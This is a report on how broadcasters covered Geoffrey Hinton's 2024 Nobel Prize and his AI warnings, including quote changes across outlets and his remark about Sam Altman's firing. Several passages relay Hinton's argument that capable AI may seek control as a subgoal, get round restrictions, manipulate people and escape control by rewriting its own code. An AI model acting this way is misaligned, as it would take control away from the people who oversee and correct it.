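# Television coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize and his AI warnings

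## The prize, and what television had already shown of Hinton

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, for work that underlies modern artificial intelligence. Within minutes Hinton, then 76, told reporters in Stockholm by telephone that such systems might one day take control. American and British television broadcasters had been interviewing him about this possibility since the spring of 2023.

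### What the Academy rewarded

The official citation reads "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". In machine learning, a computer works from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer, so it can take on tasks that nobody can spell out, such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph. Most such systems now use an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units, or nodes, that each hold a value. Training strengthens or weakens the connections between them. The design is loosely based on the brain's neurons and synapses.

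Hopfield's network, which he published in 1982, works as a memory. It can store, for example, a letter T drawn in black pixels on a grid five pixels wide and six high. This takes thirty nodes, one for each pixel, which is the number Hopfield used. Every node connects to every other, making 435 connections. The network's energy is a single number calculated from the nodes' values and the connection strengths, and storing the T means setting the strengths so that this pattern has a low energy. Given a T with three wrong pixels, the network goes through its nodes one at a time and switches a pixel between black and white wherever that would lower the energy. It stops when no switch would lower the energy further, often with the T restored. The same connections can also store an L, and a damaged letter then usually settles into the stored letter it most resembles. Hopfield compared this to a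 ball rolling into the nearest valley, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024).

Hinton wanted a machine that could find its own categories. With Terrence Sejnowski and others, he extended Hopfield's design into the Boltzmann machine, which they published in 1985. It has extra "hidden" nodes that don't represent individual pixels but let the network register how pixels go together. An equation from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann gives each possible pattern a likelihood that depends on its energy. When the machine is trained on a few hundred T's of slightly different shapes, its connections are adjusted until T-like patterns are the ones it is most likely to produce. It can then recognise a T that was not among its examples and draw new ones, which makes it an early generative model. The original version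 was slow, but Hinton kept working on the idea through the 1990s, when many researchers lost interest in neural networks. In 2006, he and three colleagues used a stack of Boltzmann machines to give larger networks a better start to their training.

There is no Nobel Prize for computer science, and Hinton already had that field's nearest equivalent, the Turing Award. His training was in experimental psychology and AI. Science News Explores' *Two AI trailblazers win the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) reported that the physics prize surprised many people. The Nobel committee responded that the tools came from physics. Hopfield's energy uses the mathematics of magnetic materials, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet and affects its neighbours. Hinton's probabilities come from statistical physics, which describes a gas by the collective behaviour of its molecules because nobody can track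 them all. Graham Taylor, a former doctoral student of Hinton's, said in Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) that the networks settle into a low-energy state, much as physical systems do. The Academy also pointed to physicists' use of neural networks, such as sifting the data behind the discovery of the Higgs particle, although being useful to physicists does not by itself make an invention part of physics.

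Neither the citation nor the press release, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), mentions AI risk. In the release, Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, spoke only of the work's benefits. The longer background text has half a sentence on a "wide-ranging discussion" of ethical issues. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggested in Communications of the ACM's *Nobel Prizes and AI* that the year's AI-related prizes might together amount to a statement about the challenges ahead. The Academy's written reasons for the physics prize give that reading little support. They concern two networks from the 1980s and what grew out of them.

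### From CBS to the resignation

Hinton gave the earliest of the television interviews before he left Google. Brook Silva-Braga of *CBS Saturday Morning* recorded it on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to a programme description that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. CBS aired it on 25 March. Hinton compared the advance of AI to the Industrial Revolution, electricity, "or maybe the wheel". Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less.

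Silva-Braga then asked for the chances of AI wiping out humanity. CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023) reports Hinton as answering that it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller answer from the recording. Hinton first laughed and put the figure somewhere between naught and 100 per cent, and after the reply CBS reported, he added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't happen. He worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". Shortly before, he had been talking about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons. The two-word quotation sounds like a forecast about machines, but the full answer is closer to a refusal to give a number, followed by a worry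 about governments. CBS's written story also included a sceptic, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere whom Hinton had mentored. Frosst did not think that current technology led naturally to human-level general AI.

On Monday 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* broke the news that Hinton had left Google, where he had worked for ten years. Prakash (2023) said in the headline of *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work because it was hard to keep "bad actors" from misusing it. Hinton's own account on Twitter was more restrained. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported. CBS News went back to the March interview for *"Godfather of artificial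 intelligence" leaves Google* (2023), so the reuse of old Hinton interviews began well before the Nobel.

More interviews followed within a day. On 2 May Hinton spoke to the BBC about a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots start to seek power, which Taylor (2023) reported in *Fortune*. On the same day he told Jake Tapper on CNN that he was "just a scientist" who had suddenly realised these systems were getting smarter than people, and that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* reported the exchange as wire copy, which other outlets could run unchanged, and the Oregon station KTVZ ran it. Hinton told Tapper that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, that a system that can program will find ways round the restrictions people put on it, and that one that has learned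 from people will be good at manipulating them. He had no solution to offer. He had not signed the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause their most powerful training runs for six months, because he thought that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't.

Hinton made the argument most fully that week on 5 May, when Geoff Bennett interviewed him for *PBS NewsHour*. In the transcript from Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton briefly lists fake news, polarisation, lost jobs and bias before turning to the risk he wanted to discuss, "super intelligent A.I. taking over control from people". Bennett asked why a machine would want to take control, and whether that required sentience. Hinton thought sentience a distraction. He asked Bennett to suppose that people give a system a goal and the ability to set its own subgoals, as a traveller who needs to reach the airport makes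 a subgoal of finding a taxi. Getting more control makes nearly every other goal easier to achieve. A capable system will notice this, and may pursue power to complete a task that its makers thought harmless. The argument doesn't assume malice, but it does assume that the system is clever enough to get its way through persuasion. To illustrate this, Hinton compared people to a two-year-old whose parent asks whether he wants peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise he could have neither.

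Bennett also raised the standard objection from critics in the field, that talk of takeover drew attention away from harms already happening, such as fraud and discrimination. Hinton replied that he was adding a threat to the list and did not want to distract from the others. He thought rival countries might cooperate on this one, since none of them would want machines in charge.

On 9 May Hinton told Hari Sreenivasan, interviewing him for *Amanpour and Company*, why he had changed his mind. For some fifty years he had assumed that making computers more like brains would make them better. Three things made him doubt this. PaLM, a Google chatbot, could explain why his jokes were funny. Chatbots held thousands of times more general knowledge than any person, with only about a trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion. And identical copies of a model, running on different machines and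 learning from different data, could pool what they had learned by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second, while two people talking exchange only hundreds.

Hinton also tried to correct the story of his resignation. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he told Sreenivasan that everybody wanted to say he had left because Google was "doing bad things", and that this was "more or less the opposite of the truth". Asked what he could say now that he couldn't say before, he answered, "Not much, really." This doesn't fit well with the talk of whistleblowing a week earlier, since whistleblowers normally expose an employer and Hinton wasn't accusing Google of anything. He was less definite about the future than the programme's title. He said it was possible that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence,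 but that prediction was like looking into fog, with the wall of fog about five years away.

### *60 Minutes* and *Newsnight*

Scott Pelley's interview with Hinton for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* aired on 8 October 2023, a year to the day before the Nobel announcement. CBS lists the thirteen-minute segment as *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023). In the interview, Hinton offered little support for the title's suggestion that responsible development would prevent a takeover. He said he could see no path that guaranteed safety, that people usually get things wrong the first time, and that they must not do so with AI because the machines "might take over". When Pelley pressed him, he called this a possibility and added, "I'm not saying it will happen." He thought that in five years AI might well reason better than people, and that one way it could escape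 control was by writing code to modify itself.

In the same segment, Hinton also praised AI's promise in medicine and drug design, and called for safety experiments, government regulation and a world treaty against military robots. He told Pelley he had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good, although headlines five months earlier had reported that he regretted his life's work. Pelley explained neural networks using football-playing robots that Hinton had no part in building, and software that sends information about each success or failure back down through its layers. That is roughly backpropagation, a training method that Hinton helped to popularise in 1986. The programme's transcript, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), does not mention the Boltzmann machine, so an editor who went to this film a year later for an explanation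 of the prize-winning work would not have found one.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the interview by adding himself to the transcript as an extra panellist. Downes reproduced Marcus's version and answered it line by line in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* Marcus agreed with Hinton about manipulation and self-written code, but not that chatbots understand what they say. He complained that Pelley and Hinton showed GPT-4 solving a riddle about house paint but never showed it failing one, and he wished the programme had "at least acknowledged that there is another side to the argument". Downes replied that people make silly mistakes too and still count as intelligent. That is a fair answer on intelligence, and the failures Marcus listed were those of 2023 chatbots. But it doesn't address his complaint about balance, which the transcript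 supports. Hinton is the only expert Pelley interviews, although CBS had included a dissenter in March.

60 Minutes broadcast an updated version on 16 June 2024 in *Agency in Crisis; The Godfather of AI; The Underboss* (2024), between a report on a women's prison and an interview with Steven Van Zandt. This gave American viewers a second chance to see it less than four months before the prize.

Hinton had already given British television a probability in May 2024, when Faisal Islam interviewed him for the BBC's *Newsnight*. He guessed that in five to 20 years there would be "a probability of half" that people would have to confront AI trying to take over. That estimate covered the chance of facing an attempt between 2029 and 2044, and he gave no figure for its success. Nor was it an update of "not inconceivable", which answered a question about the end of humanity. Still, he had laughed off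 a request for a percentage in March 2023, and fourteen months later he offered one. Islam's report, *‘Godfather of AI’ says universal basic income is a good idea*, led with Hinton's advice to Downing Street that the state should pay every citizen a fixed income, because AI would take "lots of mundane jobs" and the gains would go to the rich. Hinton also told Islam that rules for military AI, modelled on the Geneva Conventions, would probably come only "after very nasty things have happened".

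### What was on file

A newsroom that had to explain Hinton at short notice in October 2024 could thus reuse most of the explanation from earlier coverage. The nickname was already in CBS's story of March 2023, before he left Google, and nearly every broadcaster used it afterwards. It is convenient because it explains in three words why his opinion of AI should count. It also gives one person the credit for a field with several founders, and Pelley had exaggerated his role further by telling viewers that they had Hinton to thank whether AI saved the world or ended it.

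The BBC's prize-day web story, *'Godfather of AI' shares Nobel Physics Prize* (2024), has Hinton's nickname in its headline but not Hopfield's name. Hinton's resignation and warnings appear in the third paragraph, before any explanation of machine learning, and the *Newsnight* estimate appears near the end. *Newsnight* reissued Islam's interview after the award with a new description, which survives in the Lifeboat Foundation's *‘Godfather of AI’ on AI “exceeding human intelligence”*. The description added "Nobel Prize winning" before the old nickname.

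## The Stockholm press call and the first week of broadcasts

The Academy called Hinton in the middle of the night at a cheap hotel in California that had no internet and a bad phone line. He hadn't known that anyone had nominated him. He first thought the call might be a hoax, but it came from Sweden and several of the people on it had Swedish accents. At about three in the morning his time, he took questions by phone from reporters in Stockholm. He told them he was "flabbergasted" and would probably have to cancel that day's MRI scan.

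### Two questions, two warnings

Nobel Prize Outreach's *Prize announcement* (2024), on the Nobel website, includes a recording of the announcement but no transcript. However, reporters quoted the call at such length that their stories together contain most of what Hinton said about AI.

Asked about the significance of the technology, Hinton replied that it would have a "huge influence", comparable with the Industrial Revolution, except that machines would now exceed people in intellectual ability rather than strength. He said that nobody had any experience of living with things smarter than people. He expected the technology to be "wonderful in many respects", giving health care and productivity as examples, before adding that there were possible bad consequences to worry about, "particularly the threat of these things getting out of control". Live Science's *'It will be comparable with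 the industrial revolution'* (2024) kept the answer in this order. As Edwards and Hunt (2024) reported the question for CNN in *Nobel Prize in physics awarded to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton*, it did not mention danger, so Hinton volunteered the warning.

Another reporter asked Hinton about a *New York Times* article from the year before in which he had said he regretted his work, according to Scienceline's *Nobel Prize in Physics goes to two AI innovators* (2024). Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) printed almost all of his answer, in which he distinguished two kinds of regret. One is guilt over something you knew you shouldn't have done. The other is over something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may not turn out well. "That second kind of regret I have," he said. He would do the same again, but he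 worried that the overall consequence "might be systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control".

Hinton gave this second warning in answer to a reporter who had already brought up his misgivings, and he could hardly explain his regret without saying what might go wrong. The distinction also reconciles the regret in the 2023 headlines with his denial of any on *60 Minutes*, since he could feel no guilt and still fear the outcome.

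He also told the reporters that he asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whenever he wanted to know something. He didn't totally trust it, because it can hallucinate (state falsehoods as if they were facts), but he found it very useful as "a not very good expert" on almost everything.

### Moons, Smith and Hopfield

Ellen Moons had spoken only of benefits in the Academy's press release. At the announcement, she said that machine learning had enormous benefits but that "its rapid development has also raised concerns about our future", and that people collectively carry the responsibility for using it safely and ethically. Her point about how people use the technology was milder than Hinton's concern that they might not stay in charge of it.

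Reporters punctuated her words differently. Scienceline and the Associated Press (AP) began her second sentence with "Collectively". The BBC and the agency AFP attached the word to the sentence before, so that she was worried about "our future collectively". Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, ran AFP's copy as *Scientists sound AI alarm after winning Physics Nobel* (2024). The Scienceline and AP version makes better sense. The BBC also ended the quotation after "collectively", leaving out what she said about responsibility.

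Hinton spoke at more length to Adam Smith, who telephones new laureates for the Nobel website, in a call transcribed in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). Smith raised the subject of Hinton's fears about AI by asking what would allay them. Hinton said that everybody knows what to do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, and that the difficulty is political will. He had no such solution for AI. He said people had the next few years to find out whether there was any way to deal with "the existential threat of these things getting out of control and taking over". The one policy he proposed was for governments to force the big companies to spend far more of their resources on safety research, so that a company like OpenAI couldn't put it "on the back burner".

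Smith then asked about Asilomar, the 1975 conference where biologists met to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Hinton thought it was a good model and was impressed that they had managed to agree. He expected AI to be much harder, because it has many more practical applications than the cloning techniques the biologists were trying to control.

Asked whether the prize would make a difference, Hinton said he hoped it would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He was thinking of linguists who follow Noam Chomsky and regard that claim as nonsense. The website's introduction to the interview gives a slightly different hope, that the award might make people take his fears more seriously. This is a fair inference, since Smith had just suggested that the fear depends partly on how much the models understand, but Hinton was talking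 about a dispute over language, which a physics prize for the Boltzmann machine does little to settle.

Hopfield, then 91, was staying at a thatched cottage in England. He and his wife had gone out for a flu shot and a coffee, and came back to a flood of emails. He joined a press conference at Princeton by video and took questions that reporters had submitted beforehand. AFP's report on the press conference, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran as *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024), is almost entirely about danger. Hopfield said that he had watched two powerful and hazardous technologies, biological engineering and nuclear physics, arrive in his lifetime, and that he was used to technologies that could do both good and harm. He found it "very, very unnerving" that people understood so little about how modern AI systems work.

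Hopfield's reasoning came from the physics of large systems. Someone may know how the parts of a system behave without knowing what the whole will do once they interact, or whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". He gave the example of ice-nine, a crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that its inventors intend to help soldiers stuck in mud, but which freezes the world's oceans. Unlike Hinton's usual argument, this one doesn't depend on the machine being cleverer than people, since ice-nine has no intelligence. Hopfield came closer to Hinton's argument in another remark, about anything bigger and faster than people. AFP's version of the quote ended with a question about whether people and such a thing could live together peacefully, while Caltech, where Hopfield once taught, quoted him as adding "and I can also outrun you".

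Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) gives risk only one sentence in a long, celebratory account of the same event. In that sentence, Hopfield compares AI's position with that of gene editing a few decades earlier, when he and other scientists drew up ethical limits for the new technology. But AFP's emphasis did have a basis, because Hopfield said of Hinton in his own interview with the Nobel website, "I share his worries", as Skuse (2024) noted in *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*.

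### From wire copy to broadcast

Most of the broadcasters' written stories began as wire copy, and AP rewrote its copy during the day. ABC News' *Nobel Prize in physics awarded to two scientists for machine learning discoveries* preserves an early version. It first mentions risk about halfway down, in comments from Moons. It then reports that Hinton worries about "things getting out of control" but, in AP's paraphrase, "still would do it all over again". It omits the line about systems taking control.

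PBS ran a later version by Niemann, Borenstein and Corder (2024), *AI pioneers John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton win 2024 Nobel Prize*. Its opening sentence attributes the claim that machine learning creates "new threats to humanity" to "one of the winners". The story quotes Hinton on systems that "eventually take control", but drops the regret question and his statement that he would do the same again. A still later version, ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*, also drops the attribution and states that the technology "creates new threats for humanity". This presents Hinton's opinion as AP's own statement, probably because an editor wanted a shorter sentence.

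AP's last version did add that Hopfield had signed early petitions for strong control of the technology, and that he compared machine learning with work on viruses and nuclear energy, which can also help or harm. PBS kept the line "no immediate reaction from Hopfield", so its readers would have thought Hinton was the only worried laureate.

PBS otherwise gave its audience more material than most outlets did. Its page had the video of the announcement and a pointer to Geoff Bennett's 2023 interview with Hinton, so viewers could hear the call and then the longer argument behind his remarks. The page is dated 6 October, two days before the prize, so PBS evidently set it up as a live stream. The BBC's written story summarised the regret answer better, because it included the question, Hinton's willingness to do the work again and his worry. But it left out the warning he had volunteered about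 AI "getting out of control".

AFP made a similar choice in the film it sold to other broadcasters, *Duo wins Physics Nobel for key breakthroughs in AI*. The description on the clip library Kurator quotes Hinton twice, once comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution and once on systems that "eventually take control", so a producer who bought the clip had a hopeful or at least neutral line and an alarming one to use. The description mentions neither the question about regret nor the benefits to health care. RTHK's version of AFP's text quotes "take control" first and Hinton's "not inconceivable" from March 2023 soon after.

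Some outlets mentioned no danger. CTV's Toronto site used a short agency text, *University of Toronto's Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in physics* (The Canadian Press, 2024), which quoted Moons on physics research, facial recognition and translation but didn't quote Hinton. The German broadcaster DW had a film of just under two minutes, *Nobel Prize in physics for 'machines that learn'* (Williams, 2024). Its description covers only the award and its importance for modern AI, though the film itself may have gone further.

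The same caution applies to the Canadian reports. Global News posted its 8 October film, *Canada's A.I. 'godfather' wins Nobel Prize in physics* (Sorensen, 2024), with a three-sentence description and no transcript. The description mentions both Hinton's achievements and his "warnings about the dangers of A.I.", which at least shows that the newsroom treated the two as one story. The University of Toronto's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* links to and summarises the film from *The National*, CBC's main evening news programme. According to the summary, the report highlighted Hinton's support for curiosity-driven research and his part in training many of today's AI leaders. A university would naturally pick those points from a report about its own professor, so the summary is weak evidence that CBC left out the warnings.

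*60 Minutes* returned to Hinton on 13 October, in CBS News' *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis win Nobel Prizes*. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had shared the chemistry prize for an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. The video's two-sentence description presents the men as scientists the programme had featured before they won. The title of its Hinton segment a year earlier had mentioned takeover. In CBS's description, pairing him with Hassabis made the story about AI's success in science.

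Global News ran the fullest television interview of the week, publishing a video dated 14 October and a written story, *AI could ‘take control’ and ‘make us irrelevant’ as it advances* (2024). It called the interview "rare", although Hinton had spent much of 8 October on the phone to reporters. Hinton said he talked so much about loss of control because he was most concerned about the long-term dangers, which people think are "maybe just science fiction". He said nobody knew for sure how to prevent them, so they needed a great deal of research now. He also said that health care stood to gain a lot, and that nobody could see clearly ten years ahead. Ten years earlier, he said, people would have confidently predicted that there would be no model by now that could answer any question as "a not-very-good expert".

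### One sentence in four versions

A small edit to Hinton's sentence about control can make a big difference. CNN, AP and AFP all quote it with the same wording, so their version is very likely what he said.

| Where it appeared | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| CNN (Edwards and Hunt), AP (Niemann and colleagues) and AFP (RTHK) | "might be systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control" |
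| BBC | "might be systems that are more intelligent than us that might eventually take control" |
| Firstpost, in the text | "will be that these systems more intelligent than us will eventually take control" |
| Firstpost, in the headline | "AI will eventually take control" |

The agencies' version of the quote has one "might" covering the whole outcome. The BBC's version has two, so the systems might arrive and then might take control, which makes the worry slightly weaker. The most likely explanation is that a reporter was typing quickly, because the BBC's version of the Industrial Revolution remark is also looser than everyone else's. The wording could also come from a separate conversation. According to the University of Toronto's roundup, Hinton made both remarks to the BBC, and he did speak to the BBC that day. But in the BBC's story, he is answering the same question about regret that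 reporters heard on the Stockholm call.

Firstpost's *'AI will eventually take control'* (2024) changed Hinton's meaning in two steps. The Indian outlet's text replaced "might be" with "will be", but still reported him saying he was worried. The headline then dropped the worry and kept the quotation marks, so a reader who saw only the headline would think Hinton had made a flat prediction within minutes of winning a Nobel Prize.

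Editors sometimes chose milder wording than Hinton's. Global's headline was that AI "could" take control, while Hinton said in the interview that "once these artificial intelligences get smarter than we are, they will take control". He used "will" to describe a scenario he called the biggest long-term danger, so "could" is a fair way to report it. Still, he used stronger language here than on the Stockholm call, so the press may not be to blame for every "will" in the coverage.

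### CNN's earlier laureates

CNN also looked for precedents. Meg Tirrell's *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates*, which the Oregon station KTVZ ran as wire copy, compared Hinton to prizewinners who had warned about their own discoveries, mostly in their Nobel lectures. The comparison places his warning in a respectable tradition, but the earlier warnings have a mixed record.

Frédéric Joliot, who shared the 1935 chemistry prize with Irène Joliot-Curie for making artificial radioactive atoms, foresaw explosive chain reactions releasing enormous energy. The atomic bomb proved him right within ten years. He also feared that such a reaction might spread to all the elements of the planet, but that has not happened. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that microbes would become resistant to penicillin. Tirrell cites the World Health Organization's figure of 1.27 million deaths from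 antimicrobial resistance in 2019. Fleming expected resistance to come from people who bought the drug in shops and took too little, but Jeffrey Gerber, an infectious diseases physician in Philadelphia, told CNN that unnecessary prescriptions matter more.

Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 chemistry prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, called for much greater care with genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. This was more an ethical position than a forecast, and little of it can be judged right or wrong yet.

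Paul Berg won the 1980 chemistry prize for his work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. He was among the scientists who had met at Asilomar to discuss its dangers. In 2001 he said that experience and experiments had shown that the original concerns, which he and his colleagues "really believed were possible", in fact "didn't exist". He did not say that the precautions had averted a disaster. His Nobel lecture had also raised a sounder worry, about the risks of gene therapy. Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999.

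Tirrell chose these laureates because they had given warnings, so we can't tell from her list how often such warnings come true. Joliot is probably the closest match for Hinton, since he too was talking about something nobody had built. Berg's experience shows that the people who know a technology best can be sincerely wrong about its dangers. Both new laureates had discussed that precedent on 8 October, Hinton when Smith asked him about Asilomar and Hopfield when he talked about gene editing. Berg did not think the effort was wasted. He said that by admitting the risks in public, the scientists had won admiration and tolerance, which gave them the freedom to work out how to prevent anything dangerous.

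## The Toronto press conference and the remark about Sam Altman

Later on 8 October, the University of Toronto held an online press conference with Hinton, who was still in California and had slept for about two hours. After speaking for little more than a minute, he brought up Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### The remark and the explanation

Hinton treated the prize as recognition for a large community of neural network researchers. He thanked two mentors, the late David Rumelhart, who worked with him on backpropagation, and Terrence Sejnowski, his collaborator on the Boltzmann machine. He also thanked his students, whom he called "much cleverer than me" and credited with making things work. "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman," he said. He added that he had better leave it there, according to Hetzner (2024) in *New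 Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*.

The student was Ilya Sutskever. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition network so much better than its rivals that much of the field switched to neural networks. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. He was its chief scientist and a director when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

A reporter, whom the published accounts don't name, asked Hinton to elaborate. He replied that OpenAI had set out to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be better than people at most things, and to ensure that it was safe. Over time, he said, Altman turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", and Hinton thought this was unfortunate. AP's story, which ran as ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*, included OpenAI's response that it was "proud of delivering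 the most capable and safest AI systems", but no reply from Altman himself. About an hour after the press conference began, Hinton was at an impromptu party at Google's headquarters, where Sutskever was among the guests.

Hinton had said much the same four months earlier, so lack of sleep doesn't easily explain the remark. In June 2024 he gave an interview on the history of AI to the University of Edinburgh, where he had been a graduate student. Listing his students' achievements, he mentioned AlexNet and Sutskever's work on machine translation, then immediately said, "Ilya was the person who fired Sam Altman." In October he added that he was proud of the firing and gave an explanation.

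### Four votes and four days

Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit business. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, a year after Hinton's remark. Pages from the transcript are on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. It wasn't feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". He then talked to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from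 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He told a lawyer that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination".

On 17 November 2023 the four of them dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever recalled that Toner said its destruction would be consistent with its mission, and that he disagreed. He was also "very unhappy" about a proposal that weekend for a rival, Anthropic, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though the other directors were more open to it.

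Sutskever then expressed regret for his part in the board's actions and voted to reinstate Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. OpenAI rehired Altman on 21 November. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Sutskever left in May 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Asked under oath why he had left, he cited "a big new vision" that suited a new company better and did not mention a dispute over safety.

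"Fired" overstates Sutskever's power but not his initiative. He had one vote of four and could not have dismissed Altman alone, but Toner testified that the process began when he confided his concerns to her, and he wrote the case against Altman. More importantly, the remark omits that the dismissal lasted four days and that Sutskever helped to undo it, so Hinton was proud of something his student had publicly regretted. In California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial*, Altman agreed in court that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. He had earlier told a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

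### Was it about safety?

When asked about Altman's firing, Hinton talked about safety and profits. He did not say that the board had dismissed Altman over safety, but most listeners would have inferred it. Windows Central attributed such a claim to him in its headline, *Nobel Prize winner claims Sam Altman was fired for prioritizing profits*.

The main evidence against that reading had been public since March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the board's decision to remove Altman came from a breakdown in their relationship, not from "concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate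 removal" and they had not given him a chance to answer their concerns.

That is a direct denial, but it comes from an interested party. The board released the summary while announcing its full confidence in Altman and giving him back his seat. OpenAI did not release the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers separated distrust of Altman from worries about safety.

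Testimony at the trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026 mostly supported the review's finding on the immediate cause. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the court he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

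Safety did come up, as a reason why honesty mattered. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley had "real doubts" that the directors could trust what Altman told them, and that she questioned whether the non-profit board was overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Sutskever said that the way Altman behaved would not help the company reach any large aim, and he counted building AGI safely among those aims. Sutskever still held a stake in Altman's company worth about $7 billion, which gave him a financial reason to be gentler, though he also ran a competitor.

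In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. This is the closest the published testimony comes to Hinton's version, but it is weak evidence because Sutskever heard the story from Murati and never checked it with the colleague whose opinion was at issue. He admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

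On this evidence, the directors fired Altman because they didn't trust him, and at least two of them thought someone they couldn't trust was a poor choice to run a company building AGI. None of the testimony shows that they fired him for preferring profits. Hinton had more evidence for the separate claim that Altman did prefer them. Hetzner noted that a former leader of one of OpenAI's safety teams had accused Altman of starving the team of resources, and that researchers working on alignment, which aims to keep AI in line with human interests, were leaving the company.

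Altman's public position on AI policy has since moved closer to Hinton's. In September 2026, according to Axios, he backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. But this doesn't show what his priorities were in 2023.

### How the remark travelled

Hetzner's story appeared in *Fortune* the next morning, with the remark in the headline and an opening about Hinton "trashing" a chief executive. *Fortune*'s *AI godfather says he's proud his student fired OpenAI boss Sam Altman* is a short web video that begins with the thanks to the students and stops at Altman's name. It leaves out "I better leave it there" and the later explanation of the remark.

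TechCrunch and Business Insider also led with the remark. TechCrunch's text, preserved in Slashdot's *After Winning Nobel Prize, Geoffrey Hinton Said He Was Proud* (2024), opened by saying that Hinton "accepted a Nobel Prize this week" and placed the remark in "a speech Tuesday". This wording may be why several sites called the remark part of an acceptance speech. Hinton did not receive the prize until December, when his banquet speech criticised companies "motivated by short-term profits" but did not name Altman.

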